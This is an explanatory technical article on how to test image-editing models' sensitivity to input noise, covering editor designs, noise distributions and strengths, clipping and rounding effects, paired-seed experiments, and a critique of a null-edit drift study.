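# Robustness of image editors to input noise: how it is measured and what it shows about reliability

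## How image editors use their input, and what a noise test asks

An image editor is a model that takes a picture and an instruction and returns a changed picture. The instruction is usually a sentence such as "make the seat yellow". In some older systems, it is a single task fixed during training, such as turning horses into zebras. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 70 studies, sorts the requests into 21 tasks, from adding or removing an object to repairing a damaged photograph. A noise test checks one narrow property of such a model. The tester adds a small random disturbance to the picture, repeats the edit with the same instruction and measures how much the result changes.

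This also happens outside the laboratory. Suppose someone photographs a parked car, keeps the original and sends a copy through a messaging app, which compresses the file again. The two files look the same, but when the person asks an editor to paint the car red in each, one result has a darker red and a changed letter on the number plate. The second compression may have caused these differences. However, most editors use random numbers, so the editor might have produced two different pictures even from the same file. One pair of outputs is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

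### The editor as a function

Write the editor as G(x, c; s), where x is the source image, c the instruction and s the seed, the number from which the system derives every random draw it makes while generating. With the seed fixed, and on the same software and hardware, G should behave as an ordinary function: the same x and c give the same picture. Hu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Editing on the Generative Manifold*, use nearly the same notation. Their request can hold a mask that marks the editable pixels, geometric handles or a reference picture as well as text, and all of these fit into c. (Their paper is useful for its definitions only, since they describe its result tables as "hypothetical but realistic".)

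Let δ be the disturbance and D some measure of the difference between two pictures. Two comparisons then matter:

- output change = D( G(x, c; s), G(x + δ, c; s) )
- baseline variation = D( G(x, c; s), G(x, c; s′) )

Output change is how much an editor's output differs when the source image is altered but the seed stays the same, and baseline variation is how much it differs when only the seed changes. The owner of the car photograph probably changed both at once, which is why the result could not be interpreted. An editor's noise sensitivity is its output change for a stated size of δ, compared with its baseline variation.

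An editor's output should sometimes change when noise is added to its input. If a photograph is grainy and the request is only to change the car's colour, a faithful editor should leave the grain on the road, so its output will differ from the edit of a clean photograph by exactly that grain. Black Forest Labs, in *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), promises that in its mask-based editing everything outside the marked area "stays intact". Taken literally, this means that noise outside the mask passes through unchanged. An editor that removed the road's grain without being asked would change its output less in a noise test, but would be less faithful to its source.

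### Four ways of using the source

Most current editors work on a latent, a smaller array of numbers that an encoder produces by compressing the picture. A decoder then turns the edited latent back into pixels. In Qwen-Image-2.0, an editor from the Chinese company Alibaba, the encoder shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 16 and keeps 64 numbers at each remaining position, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). A colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, about 3.1 million numbers, becomes a latent of about 262,000, one twelfth as many. This compression loses some fine detail and may also remove part of any added noise. Editors differ in how they process the source before or after this step, and these differences determine where input noise can affect the edit.

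**Direct translation.** CycleGAN, published in 2017, trains one network to turn pictures of one kind into another, such as horses into zebras, and a second network to reverse the change. It needs no matched pairs of pictures. Training pushes each network to produce pictures that look like real members of its target set, and pushes the two networks together to reproduce the original picture closely when one reverses the other's edit. After training, an edit takes a single pass through one network, which works directly on pixels. The weights fix the task, so c never varies, and the standard form has no seed. Two runs on the same file therefore give the same picture, so any change in the output comes from the disturbance.

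**Partial noising.** SDEdit relies on a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove noise step by step until a picture appears. The method does not start from pure noise. It starts from the source with noise mixed in, which Hu and colleagues write as

xₜ = √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

where ε is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise and αₜ falls from near 1 towards 0 as the step number t grows. The model then denoises xₜ under the instruction. The choice of t sets the strength of the edit: a larger t gives the model more freedom to change the picture and preserves less of the source. The seed determines ε. A disturbance in the source enters once, at the start, scaled down by √αₜ and mixed with noise that is usually far larger.

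**Inversion** estimates the noise from which the model would have produced the source x. Under a sampler that adds no fresh randomness, such as DDIM, each starting noise leads to one picture, so the editor can run the steps backwards from x to get this estimate, then forwards again under a changed description. With a perfect inversion and an unchanged description, the source would come back exactly. In practice it comes back with errors, which null-text inversion reduces by tuning the model's "no text" input for each picture. Because the editor computes the starting noise from x instead of drawing it at random, a disturbance in the source shifts the starting point of the whole trajectory, along with whatever error the inversion makes.

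**Conditioning on the encoded source.** InstructPix2Pix is a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned on 450,000 triplets of instruction, "before" picture and "after" picture. *Visual Instruction Inversion* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. An encoder E turns the source picture x into a latent E(x). Generation starts from pure noise, which the seed determines. At every denoising step, the network receives the instruction and the half-finished output joined to E(x). Because the seed and the source enter separately, it is easy to vary one while holding the other fixed. Any disturbance in the source is present at every step.

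The Qwen editors follow the same idea. Qwen (2025) gave Qwen-Image-Edit two routes for the source: a vision-language model, which is a language model that also reads pictures, takes in the meaning, and the encoder takes in the appearance. Qwen-Image-2.0 joins the two kinds of information in a single sequence,

h = Concat(Eₓ, h_y)

where Eₓ is the latent of the source and h_y the vision-language model's representation of the instruction. If that model has the picture in view while it processes the instruction, noise could also reach the output through h_y. The formula leaves this open.

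Both FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-Edit now have newer successors. Alibaba's Qwen released Qwen-Image-2.1 in September 2026, as TechNode reported in *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026). Black Forest Labs released a smaller editor with 5.6 billion parameters and downloadable weights in October (*FLUX 3 Image Klein*, 2026), and FLUX 3.1 Image in December. The open releases are more convenient for noise tests because anyone with the weights can fix the seed and inspect what the encoder does to a noisy image.

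### Input noise and sampling noise

Input noise is already in the picture when the editor receives it, while sampling noise is the editor's own randomness. Much of the literature uses "noise robustness" for both, but an editor that gives similar results under different seeds may still perform badly on a grainy photograph. Zang and colleagues list "noise and randomness control" among the ways to preserve content, by which they mean control of the sampling process. They also list denoising as an editing task, in which the user wants the noise removed from the picture.

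An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows how sampling noise affects an edit. Without changing InstructPix2Pix, they searched for the instruction that best turned one example picture into its edited version. They then applied it to other pictures, using either random sampling noise or the noise from the search. On a sample of 400 before-and-after pairs, the average similarity between source and output was 0.823 with random noise and 0.847 with the reused noise. The score for change in the requested direction fell from 0.126 to 0.113. (Both scores use CLIP, a model explained below.) The choice of sampling noise therefore affected how much of the picture was preserved and how strongly it was edited, even though the source was undamaged.

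The experiment does not give a baseline for how much InstructPix2Pix's output varies with the noise. Averages over many pictures can hide large differences between two runs on the same picture, and Nguyen and colleagues report that different noises can produce large variations in the output. They had also fitted the instruction to the noise they reused, rather than fixing an arbitrary seed, and this fitting may account for some of the gain in similarity.

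### Random, realistic and adversarial disturbances

Random noise does not depend on the picture or the editor. A typical example adds an independent Gaussian number with a standard deviation of 5 to each colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This produces a faint grain that many viewers would miss. Such noise is appealing as a test because it is easy to describe, repeat and scale up, but few stored photographs have noise in quite this form.

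Realistic degradation is the damage that ordinary images carry from sensor noise, blur, compression, resizing or low light, as in the messaging-app copy of the car. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards mostly fine detail, so its errors follow the picture's edges and textures. Training may also have prepared an editor unevenly for such damage. The Qwen Team filtered out heavily compressed pictures once Qwen-Image-2.0's training reached higher resolutions, but included restoration among the editing tasks. A model trained this way might clean up compression marks even when the instruction concerns only the car's paintwork.

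An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to alter the editor's output. For example, a photographer with access to an editor's encoder can use its gradients to find a change of at most 8 levels per colour value that pushes the latent of a portrait towards that of a blank grey image. The portrait looks much the same to a person, but the editor may repaint it without preserving much of the face. When an image's owner does this to spoil later edits, the change is called a protective perturbation. The limit of 8 levels is the perturbation budget. An editor that is steady under a typical disturbance, such as random noise within this budget, can still fail under an adversarial perturbation, because the search looks for a change close to the worst the budget allows.

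### Four measures of difference

The simplest of the common measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE) between two pictures over all colour values:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest possible value, 255 on the usual scale. The result is in decibels, and a higher value means the two pictures are closer. The Gaussian noise described above has an MSE of about 25, which gives roughly 34.2 dB between the clean and the noisy picture. The Qwen Team reports 33.42 dB for the encoder and decoder of Qwen-Image-2.0 when they compress and restore small photographs without editing them, a typical error of about 5.4 levels. Passing through the encoder and decoder can therefore alter a photograph about as much as the test noise does. A noise test has to compare one edited picture with another, because comparing an edited picture with its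 source would mix the two effects.

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows of the two pictures by brightness, contrast and pattern:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean values in the window, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances, and σ₁₂ is the covariance. The small constants C₁ and C₂ keep the ratio stable in flat, dark areas. The score for a whole picture is the average over its windows, and identical pictures score 1. The Qwen-Image-2.0 encoder and decoder reach 0.9225 on the same photographs.

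LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds both pictures to a network trained to recognise images and adds up the weighted squared differences between the network's internal features for the two pictures. Despite its name, LPIPS measures distance, so a lower score means the pictures are more similar.

The CLIP model maps pictures and texts to vectors in one shared space. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors a and b, a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). It measures how alike two pictures are in content, or how well a picture fits a description. A directional version compares the change from the source picture to the output with the change from the source's caption to a caption of the desired result.

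All four have blind spots. PSNR, for one, heavily penalises a shift of a single pixel that no viewer would notice.

### The two questions

A noise test measures how much an edit changes when harmless noise is added to the input image. Noise is harmless if a person would see the same picture and want the same edit. The result is always relative to an instruction, a noise level and a baseline variation, and by itself it supports only a modest conclusion about one editor.

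Users are likely to care less about random noise than about whether the editor copes with a dim or recompressed photograph, whether a picture holds together over a series of edits, each applied to the last result, and whether a perturbation computed to mislead the editor will succeed. A noise test may help predict these outcomes because every disturbance reaches the output through the same encoder and network, but the connection is uncertain because compression errors depend on the picture and adversarial perturbations exploit the model, while random noise does neither. No standard noise benchmark covers the current editors, so the evidence has to come largely from older models and from experiments designed for other purposes.

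## Choosing the noise and adding it to the image

No standard benchmark specifies what noise to use for current editors, so each tester has to choose it. A report that gives only "Gaussian noise, level 3" leaves out most of what another tester would need to repeat the experiment. Most precedents come from tests of image classifiers, networks that name the object in a picture. The noise formulas from those tests can be used for editors, but the noise levels are usually too high.

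### The distribution

Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, give formulas for three common kinds of noise. Here x is one colour value on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), c sets the strength, and "clip" cuts anything outside the scale back to 0 or 1:

- Gaussian: clip(x + ε), with ε drawn from a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation c
- shot: clip(k / c), with k drawn from a Poisson distribution of mean c·x
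- impulse: 0 with probability c/2, 1 with probability c/2, otherwise x

Gaussian noise is the usual choice because a single number describes it and it affects every part of the picture in the same way. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, used only Gaussian noise to test three commercial vision-language models, on the grounds that different kinds of noise have very similar effects. That is plausible for models that answer questions about a picture, but worth checking for editors, whose output can change at every pixel.

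Uniform noise gives every value within a fixed range the same chance, so it has a hard maximum and is convenient to compare with an adversarial perturbation limited to the same maximum. The range should be centred on zero, because otherwise the noise also shifts the image's average brightness. Upadhyay, Chen and Akata (2021), in *Robustness via Uncertainty-aware Cycle Consistency*, tested image-translation networks such as CycleGAN with uniform noise that runs from 0 up to a limit. At the weakest level the limit is 0.2, which brightens the image by 0.1 on average, or about 25 levels out of 255. The brightening accounts for three quarters of the noise's mean squared error and the grain for the rest, so the test partly measures how the network responds to a brighter image.

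Impulse noise changes a few values drastically, as dead pixels and transmission errors do. Papers define it differently. Cohen and Gilmore replace individual colour values, which can turn a grey pixel bright red, while Upadhyay and colleagues replace whole pixels with random colours. Upadhyay and colleagues describe p as the probability of replacing a pixel, but their printed formula keeps each pixel with probability p. Using the formula with p = 0.15 would replace 85% of the picture instead of 15%.

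Shot noise comes from the random arrival of light at a sensor, and it is stronger in brighter areas. Its variance is x/c. With c = 1,300, the standard deviation is about 5 levels at mid-grey, 7 at white, 2 in deep shadow and 0 at pure black. Shot noise is closer to the noise in a real photograph than the other distributions are. However, a camera also adds noise that does not depend on the light, and its software then brightens, smooths and sharpens the image.

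In all these formulas, neighbouring pixels receive unrelated noise, except that shot noise depends on each pixel's brightness. Camera software and resizing spread noise across neighbours, which produces coarser grain. The noise test in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) varied this spatial correlation as well as the standard deviation. Independent Gaussian noise is a sensible choice for a first test of an editor because it is the easiest to reproduce. Uniform noise of equal energy can then show whether the distribution matters, and shot noise suits a test whose results are meant to apply to cameras.

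### Strength

If noise doesn't change the average brightness, its standard deviation equals the root-mean-square (RMS) change. The RMS change is the square root of the mean squared error, so the PSNR is 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMS). Uniform noise within ±a has an RMS of a/√3. When a is 16 levels, the RMS is 9.24 and the PSNR is 28.8 dB. The table compares several kinds of noise, before clipping, in a colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

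| Noise, on the 0–255 scale | RMS | PSNR | Largest change to any value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 5 | 5.00 | 34.2 dB | usually about 26 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 8 | 8.00 | 30.1 dB | usually about 41 |
| Uniform within ±16 | 9.24 | 28.8 dB | 16 |
| Either +16 or −16, at random | 16.00 | 24.0 dB | 16 |

Two kinds of noise can have the same maximum but very different mean squared errors. Shifting every value by exactly 16 produces three times the mean squared error of uniform noise within ±16. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 has less than a third of the uniform noise's mean squared error, yet its largest changes go well past 16, because a normal distribution has no upper limit and the picture contains 3.1 million values. Some testers still describe Gaussian noise by a "maximum". *Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI* (2022) defines this maximum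 as the size that 5% of the draws exceed. By that definition, a maximum of 16 means a standard deviation of 8, and roughly 150,000 values in the picture change by more than 16.

Reports should also state the pixel scale and whether a figure is a standard deviation or a variance. The software library behind *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) takes noise strength as a fraction of the maximum pixel value, so a setting of 0.1 means 25.5 levels in an 8-bit image. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) gives the variance of its Gaussian noise as 0.26, but in ImageNet-C, the classifier benchmark the paper draws on, 0.26 is a standard deviation. A variance of 0.26 would mean a standard deviation of 0.51, almost twice as large.

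*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage to photographs at five severities. Many later tests copy these severities. For Gaussian noise, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) lists the standard deviations as 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, or 20 to 97 on the 0–255 scale. Even the weakest noise is four times as strong as the faint grain described earlier, and most viewers would notice it at once.

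A test of harmless noise should start much lower. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) used Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 2 and 6. These values only make sense on the 0–255 scale, where they correspond to peak signal-to-noise ratios of 42.1 and 32.6 dB. The upper limit depends on what a person can still see. *SwordBench* (2026) left out ImageNet-C's fifth severity level because the damage often hid the object. Similarly, if noise has made a car's number plate unreadable, a changed letter in the edited picture is weak evidence that the editor is unstable.

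Different kinds of damage can have the same severity label but differ widely in pixel error. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured the PSNR of ImageNet-C's levels on 5,000 photographs. At level 3, it was 15.8 dB for Gaussian noise and 26.7 dB for JPEG compression, so the noise had about 3.5 times the RMS error. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) instead tries to match its levels by perceived damage. Its moderate level is either Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 or impulse noise on 10% of the pixels. On a mid-grey picture, before clipping, the mean squared error is 0.09 for the Gaussian noise and 0.025 for the impulse noise. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) expresses any damage as the standard deviation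 of the Gaussian noise that would produce the same score on a chosen quality measure.

Matching noises by RMS is the most practical choice for an editor test, because the tester can compare the input RMS directly with the RMS change in the output. Equal RMS does not guarantee equal difficulty. In *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023), a new set of noisy pictures reduced classifiers' accuracy more than ImageNet-C did at the same severity label, although ImageNet-C's noise was 69% larger by L2 norm. The L2 norm is the RMS multiplied by the square root of the number of values, so it grows with the size of the picture even when the grain looks the same. RMS is therefore the better figure to report.

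### Levels and draws

Testing at a single noise level cannot show whether the output changes in proportion to the noise or jumps at some threshold. Four or five levels, each about double the last, cover a wide range with a moderate amount of computation. At each level the tester should use several draws, which are separate random patterns of the same strength. In a picture with 3.1 million values, the energy of two Gaussian draws differs by only about 0.1%, so comparing their outputs shows whether the editor reacts to the particular pattern.

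Cohen and Gilmore repeated part of their evaluation with three further draws of the noise. The accuracy gain they were measuring was several percentage points or more, and its standard deviation between draws was at most 0.26 points. However, they averaged over 1,500 images, so relying on a single draw is riskier when testing one photograph. They also fixed the random seeds so that every network received identical noisy images, a practice worth copying when comparing editors. It also helps to reuse each noise pattern at every level, multiplied by the required strength, so that differences between levels come from strength alone.

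*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) created its noise levels by applying each disturbance, including Gaussian noise, repeatedly to its own output for up to 20 steps. Without clipping, 20 steps of noise with standard deviation 5 would be equivalent to one addition with standard deviation 22.4. Clipping after each step changes the result in dark areas. A pure black region becomes about 15 intensity levels brighter on average, compared with 9 for the single addition. Noise levels are easier to interpret when each is made independently from the original image.

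### Where to add the noise

The noise should be added to the pixels, because the test measures how the editor responds to a slightly different picture. A tester who has the model's weights could add noise to the latent instead, but this bypasses the encoder, and the vision-language model in an editor such as Qwen-Image-Edit would still receive a clean picture. Adding noise to the latent is useful for finding out which part of an editor is sensitive. However, the strength of that noise can't be measured as PSNR until the decoder has turned the latent back into pixels, and the noisy latent may not correspond to any ordinary photograph.

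Testers should add noise after any resizing, just before the editor reads the image. They should also test at the image size people use with the editor. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), results on 32-by-32-pixel images did not predict classifiers' robustness on larger images.

Saving a noisy picture in a lossy file format can alter it further. ImageNet-C consists of lightly compressed JPEG files, so its noisy pictures also carry some compression damage. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), models performed better on corruptions added in memory than on the published files. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore treats noise "in memory" and "on disk" as separate tests. PNG avoids the problem because it stores 8-bit values without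 loss. The clean picture should go through the same steps as the noisy one.

### Clipping, rounding and resizing

Three ordinary operations can change the noise without any warning from the software.

Clipping affects values near black and white. A pure black pixel can only become brighter, so Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 raises a black area by 2 levels on average and loses half its energy there. White areas darken by the same amount. At a standard deviation of 20 the shift is 8 levels, enough to reduce the contrast of black letters on a white number plate. ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.38 on a 0-to-1 scale, which should give a PSNR of 8.4 dB. Becker and colleagues measured 10.6 dB, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.29. At the weakest level the gap was only 0.4 dB.

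At the other extreme, rounding can remove very weak noise. An 8-bit file holds only whole numbers, so a change of less than half a level disappears. With a standard deviation of 0.1, only about 2 of the picture's 3.1 million values would change. The editor would receive practically the same file twice, so a steady result would not show that it is robust to noise. At 0.2, rounding reduces the RMS change to 0.11, while from about 1 upwards it makes little difference. Cohen and Gilmore round down, which darkens a picture with Gaussian noise by about half a level on average. This hardly matters at their weakest setting of 20 levels, but an editor test with a standard deviation of 1 or 2 should round to the nearest whole number.

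Shrinking an image averages out some of its noise. If the software replaces each block of k by k pixels with its mean, the standard deviation of independent noise falls by a factor of k. Suppose a tester adds noise of standard deviation 5 to a photograph 4,096 pixels wide, and the editor shrinks it to 1,024 before encoding. Then k is 4, the standard deviation drops to 1.25, and the PSNR rises from 34.2 to 46.2 dB. Other resizing methods reduce noise by different factors, and coarse grain survives better than fine grain. An editor that shrinks its input may therefore look more robust than one that keeps full resolution, even if the two networks are equally sensitive. Protective perturbations face the same problem, since an image's owner needs them to survive resizing.

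Testers can address all three problems by recording the noise that the editor actually receives. With an open model, they can save the pixel array that enters the encoder for the clean picture and for the noisy one, then subtract the first from the second. The mean of the difference shows any change in brightness, and its RMS gives the true strength of the noise. With a commercial service, testers can measure only the uploaded file, and they should report this limit along with any resizing that the service documents.

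### A complete specification

For example, a tester might try an open editor that works at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels on the photograph of the parked car, with the instruction to paint it red. The tester first crops and resizes the photograph to that size and saves it as an 8-bit PNG, which is the clean source. The tester then draws four Gaussian patterns with recorded seeds and scales each to four strengths. To check whether the type of distribution affects the result, the tester also draws four uniform patterns with the same RMS as the third strength.

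| Noise, on the 0–255 scale | RMS | PSNR before clipping | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 1 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 2 | 2 | 42.1 dB | 4 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 5 | 5 | 34.2 dB | 4 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 10 | 10 | 28.1 dB | 4 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 20 | 20 | 22.1 dB | 4 |
| Uniform within ±17.3 | 10 | 28.1 dB | 4 |

For each noisy version, the tester adds the pattern to the clean source in floating-point arithmetic, clips the result to 0–255, rounds to the nearest whole number and saves a PNG. The tester then records the mean, RMS and largest value of the difference from the clean source at the encoder's input, and reports these figures instead of the nominal ones. If the RMS at standard deviation 20 is far below 20, clipping has probably removed the rest of the noise, and the photograph may be too dark or too bright for that noise level.

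This gives 21 input pictures, one clean and 20 noisy. Running each with the same three editor seeds takes 63 edits for one photograph and one instruction. Fifty photographs with one instruction each would take 3,150 edits, or just under nine hours at ten seconds per edit. Leaving out the uniform noise would save 12 edits per photograph, but the experiment would then not test whether the result depends on the noise distribution.

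## Separating the effect of noise from the editor's own variation

The 63 edits of the parked car include one for every combination of source image and seed. Comparing a random edit of the clean photograph with a random edit of a noisy copy would mix the effects of noise and seed, as in the messaging-app example. The easiest way to avoid this is to compare only edits that share a seed. If a commercial service doesn't let the tester set the seed, the tester has to measure the editor's own variation and subtract it.

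### The paired design

In a paired design, the tester edits the clean and the noisy source with the same instruction, settings and seed, so that only the source differs. In the car experiment, pairing each of the 20 noisy pictures with the clean photograph at each of three seeds gives 60 comparisons, or 12 for each combination of kind and strength of noise. The three edits of the clean photograph can also be compared with one another, and these three pairs measure the baseline variation.

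An output change far below the baseline variation means that the noise matters less than the choice of seed. If the two are about equal, the noise changed the edit about as much as a new seed would have. The output change also includes any grain from the input noise that a faithful editor preserves. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 levels can add an RMS change of about 5 levels in this way.

The seed fixes the starting noise in InstructPix2Pix, the noise mixed into the source in SDEdit, and any fresh noise that a sampler draws at each step. The tester must reset the random number generator before each edit, or the second edit will continue the sequence where the first one stopped. The two sources must also have the same dimensions, because they determine the shape of the latent, which the noise array must match. These precautions don't apply to CycleGAN, which has no seed.

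Using the same seed does not remove all of the editor's own variation. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order from run to run, which changes the rounding, and a service may use a language model that rewrites the instruction with some randomness of its own. The tester can check for such effects by editing the clean photograph twice with the same seed. If the results differ, the test cannot reliably detect a noise effect smaller than that difference.

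A single seed may also be unrepresentative. With one seed, the editor might paint only the car's body but come close to painting the wheels as well. Faint grain could then be enough to make it paint them, which would change the output a lot. With another seed, the same grain might change almost nothing. A tester who used either seed alone would reach the wrong conclusion about the editor. It is better to use several seeds and report the result for each one alongside the average. Three seeds are enough to reveal a large disagreement, but not to estimate how often faint grain causes such a large change.

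### When the service offers no seed

Without a fixed seed, every comparison between a clean and a noisy source mixes the effect of the noise with the editor's own variation. A tester can separate the two by repeating the runs, but only when using a squared Euclidean distance, such as the mean squared error.

Let A be an edit of the clean photograph and B an edit of the noisy one, each written as a list of colour values from 0 to 1. Let ‖A − B‖² stand for the mean squared difference between them. Each edit is an average picture plus a random deviation:

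A = a + u and B = b + v

Here a is the average of many edits of the clean photograph, b is the average of many edits of the noisy one, and the deviations u and v average to zero. The tester wants ‖a − b‖², the squared mean shift. If A′ and B′ are further independent runs on the same two files, the expected distances are:

- clean to noisy: E‖A − B‖² = ‖a − b‖² + E‖u‖² + E‖v‖²
- clean to clean: E‖A − A′‖² = 2E‖u‖²
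- noisy to noisy: E‖B − B′‖² = 2E‖v‖²

The cross terms disappear because the deviations of separate runs are unrelated. Subtracting half of each within-group distance leaves the shift:

‖a − b‖² = E‖A − B‖² − ½E‖A − A′‖² − ½E‖B − B′‖²

Suppose the average squared distances are 0.020 from clean to noisy, 0.012 from clean to clean and 0.014 from noisy to noisy. Subtracting half of each of the last two from the first gives a squared mean shift of 0.020 − 0.006 − 0.007 = 0.007. On the 0–255 scale, this is an RMS shift of about 21 levels, while the uncorrected 0.020 would give 36. The editor's own variation accounts for 65% of the uncorrected squared distance.

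The correction misses cases where noise leaves the average picture unchanged but makes individual edits more erratic, for instance by producing a wider range of reds around the same mean. The tester should therefore also compare the two within-group distances. In the example, the noisy edits differ from one another slightly more than the clean ones do. A paired test would detect such changes, because its expected squared distance is ‖a − b‖² + E‖u − v‖², where u and v now come from the same seed. The corrected figure is therefore a lower bound on what a paired test of the same editor would find.

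With four runs on each file, the tester has 16 clean-to-noisy pairs and six pairs within each group. The estimate can be negative when the true shift is small, and rounding negative values up to zero before averaging over photographs would bias the result upwards. To check whether a shift could be due to chance, the tester can pool the eight outputs and recalculate the shift for all 35 ways of dividing them into two groups of four. If the noise had no effect, the real division would give the largest value only about 3% of the time. Alternating between clean and noisy requests also helps the tester avoid mistaking an unannounced update to the service for an effect of the noise.

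The correction does not apply exactly to LPIPS. *One Evaluation Is Enough* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes LPIPS as a sum of squared differences between weighted, normalised network features, so the algebra works for the average features of each group of pictures. Because the network is nonlinear, those averages are not the same as the features of the group's average picture. A corrected LPIPS of 0.007 therefore describes a shift in average features, and the LPIPS between the two average pictures may be quite different. PSNR is a logarithm, so the tester has to convert it back to mean squared error before subtracting.

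### Null edits and the Drift Kernel

An editor can change a picture even when nobody has asked it to. In *The Drift Kernel*, a paper for the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, Seetha Ram and Elavazhagan measured these changes by running null edits, with instructions such as "Do nothing". They tested InstructPix2Pix and three image generators that can edit through partial noising, Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL (SDXL). Each model edited 10,000 aerial views, faces, natural scenes and artworks under three null instructions, producing 30,000 outputs. They then ran 100 of the pictures at four strengths, adding three stricter instructions such as "Copy this image exactly, pixel-perfect".

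They define the drift kernel as the expected squared difference between the output I′ and the original I₀ at strength σ, and fit a simple law to it:

K(σ) = E[‖I′ − I₀‖² | σ] ≈ k·σ² + c

The constant c is the drift that would remain at zero strength, and k determines how quickly drift grows. Their theoretical argument starts from a latent μ with Gaussian noise ε of standard deviation σ. For small noise, the decoder D behaves almost linearly:

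D(μ + ε) ≈ D(μ) + J·ε

J is the decoder's Jacobian, a table of how much each output value moves when each latent value changes slightly. Averaging the squared length of J·ε over the noise gives σ²·Tr(JJᵀ), so k = Tr(JJᵀ), the sum of the squares of all the entries in J. Seetha Ram and Elavazhagan conclude that drift comes from the decoder's structure and that no choice of wording can remove it.

The table shows the average LPIPS between original and output at each strength, with the fitted k for the null instructions.

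| Model | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.4 | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.043 | 0.117 | 0.146 | 0.215 | 0.0345 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.038 | 0.142 | 0.198 | 0.345 | 0.0685 |
| SDXL | 0.045 | 0.181 | 0.238 | 0.364 | 0.0710 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.090 | 0.094 | 0.0023 |

SDXL's LPIPS rises from 0.045 to 0.364, while InstructPix2Pix's stays near 0.09. The fits for the three Stable Diffusion models have R² values of 0.96 to 0.98, so the law accounts for nearly all the variation between the four averages. If K is a mean squared error on a 0-to-1 scale, as its size suggests, SDXL's fitted law gives an RMS change of about 30 levels at the highest strength.

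In these results, σ is the strength of the noise that the editor itself adds to a clean source picture. A larger σ means a stronger edit, so more drift is expected. The curves therefore do not show how grain already in a photograph affects the edit. InstructPix2Pix does not use partial noising, so σ hardly affects it, as expected.

The decoder argument is also weaker than the good fits suggest. In it, noise goes straight to the decoder without passing through the denoising network, whose purpose is to remove that noise. If the decoder alone determined k, models with the same decoder should drift at the same rate. InstructPix2Pix has the same decoder as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a fine-tuned version of its denoising network, yet its k is one fifteenth as large. Seetha Ram and Elavazhagan also tested artificial decoders. A linear one followed the law almost perfectly, but the algebra above shows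 that any linear decoder must do so.

Another of their measurements suggests that the denoising network plays a part. As σ increases, SDXL's output moves closer to the text of the instruction, with CLIP similarity rising from 0.152 to 0.184. SDXL learned from captions, so it probably treats "Do nothing" as a description of a picture and not as a command. That would also explain why stricter wording did not help. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, k was 17% higher with the copy instructions than with the null ones. An editor trained to follow instructions might respond differently.

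Four strengths are too few to establish the shape of the curve. A straight line in σ fits the LPIPS averages for SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5 better than a line in σ² (R² of 0.98 against 0.94). The software may explain this. If the study used Diffusers, a common software library, the strength setting determined what share of the 15 denoising steps the editor ran, rounded down. The four strengths would then correspond to 1, 3, 4 and 6 steps, and SDXL's LPIPS follows these numbers almost exactly (R² of 0.999). This explanation is a guess, and four points are too few to confirm it, but it shows that a good fit to σ² is little evidence for the decoder theory.

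The study also used the same seed, 42, for every run. The definition of K includes an average over the editor's random draws, but the experiment used one set of draws and averaged over pictures and instructions instead, so it cannot show how much a null edit of one photograph varies from seed to seed. All four models date from 2022 or 2023, and current editors use the source differently.

A null edit can change the picture by 10 or 20 levels, which is another reason to compare edits with each other rather than with the original photograph. The study's mathematics can also be adapted to a noise test by replacing the decoder with the whole editor G. For small input noise of standard deviation τ and a fixed seed, the expected squared output change is about τ²·Tr(J_G·J_Gᵀ), where J_G describes how the output responds to the source's pixels. This version has no constant c because the two edits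 are identical without noise. If the outputs in a paired test still clearly differ as τ approaches zero, the seed probably doesn't control all the randomness.

### How much results vary between seeds

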